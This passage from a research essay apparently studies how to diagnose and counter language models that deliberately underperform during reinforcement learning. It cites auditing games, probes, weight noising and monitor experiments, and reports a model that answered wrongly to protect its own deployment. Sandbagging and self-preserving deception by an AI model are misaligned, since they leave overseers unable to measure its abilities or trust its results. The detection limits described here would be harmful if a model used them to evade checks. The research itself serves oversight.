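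A fixed rule can also be easier to maintain than a general intention to fail. Jang and colleagues trained one model to choose wrong answers on multiple-choice questions and another to choose answers by a rule unrelated to the subject matter. RL raised the first model's accuracy from 25 to over 50 percent but didn't improve the second, even though the second followed its rule less reliably. Attempts that follow the same rule give the same answer and earn the same reward, so RL has no difference between them to reinforce. A model stopping at the demonstrator's level would have a harder task, since it must answer some questions well and judge which ones to fail. A graded reward would make the task harder still, because even small differences between attempts could be reinforced.

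### Evidence that would favour each side

A sharp drop in reward at the start of RL, on problems the model had just solved with the same sampling settings, would be evidence of reversion. The evidence would be stronger if performance recovered when the developer removed one suspected cue, such as an instruction about the answer format. It would be evidence against reversion if the model kept solving its demonstrated problems when every cue changed.

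A plateau that moved with the demonstrator would be consistent with a floor. If one copy of a model stopped at 40 problems after learning from a demonstrator who solves 40, and another stopped at 60 after learning from one who solves 60, the demonstrator would clearly be influencing the limit. But ordinary copying would produce the same result, so researchers would also need to show, for example with a password, that the model could still solve the harder problems.

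If the reply based on shared weights is right, a model won't fully maintain such a boundary. After RL on other tasks, it should start to solve some undemonstrated problems, even before RL has reinforced any success on them. The password-locked models give this prediction some support, because locks that separated problems only by difficulty were less reliable than locks that separated them by subject. The biosecurity model's response to its tag is evidence against the prediction when the boundary is clearly labeled.

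A direct test would train a model to hold back only when it reads its own text or reasoning, warm-start it with SFT on someone else's answers, and then run RL. The attempt with empty reasoning came closest, but SFT removed the habit of holding back, so there was nothing left to test with RL.

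## Diagnosing and treating a plateau at the demonstrator's level

A developer may have to work out why a model plateaued using only that model and one training run. In the running example, the model solves 50 problems after SFT and still solves about 50 after 1,000 steps of RL.

### Four explanations for the same score

A model may plateau at the demonstrator's level because it can't do better, because SFT narrowed its attempts too much, because the reward gives no extra credit for better work, or because it is underexploring on purpose. The table shows what a developer would expect to see in each case.

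| Explanation | Reward curve | Hundreds of attempts at each of the 30 problems | Similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do no better | Levels off near 50 | Almost no successes | Stalls at about the same difficulty |
| SFT narrowed its samples | Levels off near 50 | Almost no successes, but more from an early SFT checkpoint | Does better on tasks unlike the demonstrations |
| The reward misses better work | Levels off even if the work varies in quality | Independent markers find better answers that earned nothing extra | Does better where the marking is more exact |
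| The model is underexploring on purpose | Stays flat after the switch, or rises and then stops | Almost no successes | Does better where a high score costs it nothing |

The reward curve barely separates these cases, and sampling more attempts mainly helps to identify a faulty reward. Suppose the developer samples 256 attempts at each of the 30 problems and all 7,680 fail. The developer can be 95 percent confident that the average success rate is below about 0.04 percent, but this result would be the same whether the model can't solve the problems or avoids solving them. If an early SFT checkpoint solves some of them, the model isn't simply unable. A sandbagging model might also show this pattern if SFT first weakened its habit of failing and then tied the model to the demonstrator's answers.

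Attempts can also become too similar during RL, regardless of what happened in SFT. *R^3* (2026) reports that the entropy of a model's answers often collapses early in RL, which makes performance level off too soon. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) identifies a similar collapse in strong models that train on problems they already mostly solve. Nearly identical attempts can therefore occur without exploration hacking.

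A faulty reward is easiest to overlook when the work has no single right answer. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) with the preferences of a reference judge. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge 66.2 percent of the time among low-reward answers but only 40.3 percent among high-reward ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that reward models that give each answer a single score can't reliably tell excellent answers from good ones. Under such a reward, a model could produce better work than its demonstrator's without RL reinforcing it. The developer can check for this by asking experts to compare answers that earned the same reward.

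If the model solves different problems on different attempts, rather than the same 50 every time, RL should be improving it. A flat curve would then suggest a fault in the training, such as too low a learning rate or too strong a KL penalty.

### The same training on another model

One way to find such a fault is to repeat the SFT and RL on a comparable model with no reason to hold back. If that model also stops at 50, the demonstrations, the reward or the training setup probably explain the plateau. If it reaches 75, they can't fully explain it, and the developer should look for a cause specific to the first model.

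Jang and colleagues require a check of this kind for their model organisms. They attribute a failure to the model's strategy only if the same RL works on an unlocked model, or on the locked model in a different context. Their biosecurity experiment met this requirement because the original Qwen3-14B improved both with and without the evaluation tag.

The researchers could compare the locked model with the original because they had locked it themselves. A developer who suspects a new model of exploration hacking has no copy without that behavior to compare it with. An older or smaller model may plateau at 50 because it is less capable, and a model from the same family might also be exploration hacking.

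The auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran shows that comparisons between models can mislead. The small honest reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 97 percent at tic-tac-toe, well above some much larger models, so an honest large model could seem to be losing on purpose. Another of the five models, Yew, was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team looking for sandbaggers expected more from a model of its apparent size, found its repeated mistakes suspicious, and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95 percent.

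A series of models gives a better baseline than a single model. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests looking for performance that rises with scale and then falls, particularly on tasks where a model might have an incentive to sandbag. The tic-tac-toe scores are a reason to treat a single drop cautiously. A drop on several related tasks, but not on equally hard tasks without that incentive, would be more informative.

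### Changing only the stakes

The developer can give the same model the same problems under different descriptions, which avoids comparing different models. Greenblatt proposes relabelling safety research as capabilities research, or the reverse, and checking whether performance changes greatly. The label shouldn't affect how hard the work is. If the model solves 12 of the 30 problems under one label and none under the other, it can solve those 12, and neither a faulty reward nor narrow sampling readily explains why the label matters.

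Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, created a contrast like this with Mistral Large. They used the system prompt to tell the model to do as well as possible on school mathematics, but included a developer's note in the files warning that the company wouldn't deploy a model that did too well. In the control version, the note warned against doing badly instead. Given the first note, the model solved 20 of 30 problems, and in some of its reasoning it wrote that it was answering wrongly to protect its deployment.

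*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a version that uses harmless data-analysis questions. The prompt presents them as a test of the ability to falsify research. The model is told that it has answered ten correctly and that one more correct answer would lead the developers to remove its ability to sabotage research, which would also make it much less capable. If the model then underperforms, this shows that it is willing to sandbag when it believes such a claim, but not that it sandbagged on any other test, including the one where the developer saw a plateau.

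A drop in performance doesn't show why a model underperformed, either. When Jang and colleagues gave frontier models the most information about their supposed training, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with a prompt that didn't mention training. But that information included a suggestion to underperform, and most of the models that underperformed did so because the questions seemed dangerous. A fair comparison would use two descriptions of training that differ in the consequences they describe but don't suggest what the model should do.

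If the score stays the same, the developer learns less, because the model may not believe the new description, may avoid the 30 problems regardless of the label, or may be unable to solve them.

### A few demonstrations from above the plateau

Suppose the developer pays an expert to solve five of the 30 problems, fine-tunes the model briefly on the answers, and tests it on the other 25. The five answers don't contain solutions to the other 25, so a large and rapid gain on those suggests that the model already had much of the skill. The developer should sample many attempts at each of the 25 to avoid missing a small rise in the success rate.

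An expert's answer may teach a method that works on several problems, so ordinary learning also produces gains, as it did for some honest models in the auditing game. The developer therefore needs to give the same five answers to a comparison model. If that model learns to solve 2 of the 25 problems and the suspect model learns to solve 18, new learning probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

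Even then, the developer doesn't know why the competence was hidden. A model that SFT had narrowed might recover its old methods just as quickly as a sandbagging model would stop sandbagging. Greenblatt suggests comparing the gains across fields. If a few demonstrations raise performance on safety research much more than on equally difficult work elsewhere, it is more plausible that the model had a motive for holding back. He also accepts that removing the underperformance may never establish that it was intentional.

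If the gains don't spread, the model may lack the ability, but it may also be sandbagging. Oak, the selective sandbagger in the auditing game, didn't improve on its hacking puzzles after a demonstration from another task. The five demonstrations therefore need to resemble the other 25 problems as closely as possible, including in whatever might have prompted the model to hold back.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on why the developer is training the model. A developer who only wants to improve a model's math can accept the gain whatever its source, but one measuring a dangerous ability can't, because the demonstrations may have taught the model something new, as Stastny and Shlegeris warn in their Redwood Research essay.

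### How well detection works

The checks so far look for hidden ability. It is harder to distinguish models that hold back from models that don't. In the auditing game, before the team could train the models, it put the probability of sandbagging above 90 percent for each of the three honest models. It gave Cedar, which held back on many tests, only 25 percent, and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Training raised its estimate for Cedar to 96 percent, but lowered its estimate for Oak from 93 to 49 percent. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the stated probabilities are probably exaggerated, but the team still misclassified three of the five models at the end.

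Many of the false alarms came from reading transcripts. An automated reader flagged an honest model, Baobab, because its score of 49.9 percent on science questions was so close to 50, which the reader took as a possible sign that the model was controlling its score. Someone could make the same mistake in the running example, since a score of 50 looks suspicious only to a person who already suspects the model.

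Linear probes trained to recognise deception did better. Cedar's scores were clearly elevated across many tests, but the probes also reacted to harmless habits of speech in other models and didn't work properly on Oak. The team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports ordinary models' answers to 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on three and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models made no false confessions. A developer who relied on confessions would therefore reach different conclusions about equally honest models.

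Jang and colleagues had much more success. They asked gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate how suspicious each answer from their locked coding model looked, based only on the code and a short justification. For comparison, it also rated answers from smaller Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) that did badly because they were less capable. At similar accuracy, it reliably rated the locked model's answers as more suspicious. It distinguished them slightly less well when given more general instructions. The method also worked on the biosecurity model. Monitors that could read the locked models' reasoning worked too, because these models openly discussed underperforming.

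Jang and colleagues compared their sandbaggers with ordinary small models, while Taylor and colleagues included honest models designed to cause false alarms. In an earlier practice round of the auditing game, which used simpler models, the team found one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the three honest models. Simple sandbagging is therefore often detectable, but neither study gives an error rate for an unfamiliar model. Taylor and colleagues had ten models in total and one team of investigators, and Jang and colleagues tested models from one family.

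Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if deliberate plateaus are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plateaus are deliberate, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. It would flag nine deliberate plateaus and 99 others, so about one flag in twelve would be correct.

Weight noising is another way to look for hidden ability. The developer adds random numbers to the model's weights and checks whether the model's score improves. Noise normally damages a model, but it may disrupt a habit of failing before it destroys the underlying skill. Tice and colleagues divided the best score with noise by the score without it. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that weren't sandbagging and between 1.18 and 10.3 for those that were, and a simple classifier using it was about 96 percent accurate. Two noisy copies of Mistral Large solved all 30 mathematics problems.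 A model with a two-in-three chance of solving each problem would do that by luck about once in 190,000 tries.

Later results were mixed. Moderate noise temporarily improved Jang and colleagues' locked coding model. In the auditing game, however, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where models held back and 1.04 where they didn't, both within the range that Tice and colleagues found for honest models. Greenblatt, Stastny and Shlegeris also consider noise as a way to force exploration during RL, but report that early attempts didn't help.

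Stastny and Shlegeris are pessimistic about getting conclusive evidence of sandbagging and about doing anything useful with it, so they treat training as the main countermeasure.

### Remedies that supply better attempts

Greenblatt's notes propose several ways to get good attempts into training when the model doesn't produce them. These methods differ in what they add and how much human work they require.

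| Remedy | Raises the demonstrator's level? | Supplies attempts the model withholds? | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better demonstrations | Yes | Yes, up to the new level | Produce complete good answers |
| Trajectory edits | Yes, at the edited steps | Yes, at the edited steps | Find a weak step and write a better one |
| Feedback on parts of a trajectory | No | No, but it rewards partial successes | Judge a step without relying on the final result |
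| Several models trained together | Only if another model does better | Yes, if another model makes the attempt | Recognise the best attempt |

Better demonstrations are the most direct remedy. If a new demonstrator solves 65 problems, SFT can raise the floor from 50 to 65, though the same question remains for the other 15. The effort of producing demonstrations grows quickly as tasks get longer. For problems with known solutions, Stastny and Shlegeris mention the easier option of generating reasoning that leads to the solution and training on it. This provides a successful example, but the reasoning may not be a good guide to solving problems when no answer is supplied.

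Trajectory edits need less writing. A person changes a small part of one of the model's own attempts and trains the model to imitate the change. Suppose one of the 30 problems requires three key steps, and the model has an independent 1 in 100 chance of taking each, so it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If an expert writes one key step into the attempt, the model's chance of finishing from there is 1 in 10,000. With two steps written in, it is 1 in 100. In the run of 32,000 groups described earlier, about 0.5 groups would contain a success with no steps written in, 51 with one step and 4,750 with two.

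The expert has to know which step is missing, and the model can still avoid the steps that follow. Editing also requires that people can read the model's reasoning. Greenblatt leaves open whether edits would work on the long and sometimes strange reasoning of current models. For longer projects, Stastny and Shlegeris suggest that people could supply a plan for dividing the task, while a trusted model demonstrates the subtasks it can do well.

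Feedback on parts of a trajectory scores each step separately without changing the model's attempt. In the three-step example, any given key step would appear at least once in about 15 percent of groups of 16 attempts, so RL could reinforce each step long before the model produced a complete solution. If the model never takes one of the steps, though, feedback on the others won't teach it that step.

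Some evidence from automatic marking supports the idea. Jang and colleagues found that models had more difficulty resisting RL on programming tasks with several tests per problem than on multiple-choice questions, because attempts that passed different numbers of tests earned different rewards. Their most firmly locked coding model still resisted. Human feedback adds another risk. A judge may mark down an unfamiliar step that would have worked, which would train the model back towards the demonstrator's methods.

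Finer scoring can also fix a reward that fails to credit better work, provided the judges can recognize such work. In *Chasing the Tail*, refining the rubrics with four pairs of excellent answers raised agreement on high-reward answers from 40.3 to 49.2 percent. A developer whose model is stuck at the demonstrator's level may have to get excellent answers from another source.

Training several models together can supply attempts that no person could write. All the models try each problem, and the developer trains each of them on the best trajectory any of them finds. The benefit comes mostly from differences between the models. If five models each solve a problem once in a million attempts, pooling their attempts makes a success only five times as likely. But if one of the five solves it in 1 percent of attempts, the others can learn from its successes almost at once.

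To prevent this, every model would have to avoid the same solutions. Greenblatt argues that they would need to agree on an exact boundary, and then on a new one whenever training weakened this avoidance in any of them. Stastny and Shlegeris expect the method to work well when each model has arbitrarily settled on one of many approaches, because different models will probably settle on different ones. They expect it to work much less well when every model can tell which successful action to avoid.

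Researchers already share attempts between models for ordinary reasons. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method in which different language models generate answers independently, learn from each other's verified attempts, and later work alone. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of sharing and draws attention to the cost of reusing another model's attempts directly. RL methods often correct for borrowed data by weighting each attempt by

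w = p_learner(y | x) / p_peer(y | x)

where p_learner and p_peer are the probabilities that the two models give to attempt y. If the learner would produce a solution once in a million attempts and its peer once in 100, the weight is 0.0001, and the update almost disappears. This correction would discard the very attempts that an underexploring model withholds. Ordinary SFT on the peer's solution gives it full weight, which makes it the better choice here.

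The people running such an ensemble have to identify the best attempt, even though they don't have to solve the problems themselves. Checking the final answer may be enough for the 30 mathematics problems. But a judge who can't tell an excellent research plan from a good one may train all the models on the weaker plan.
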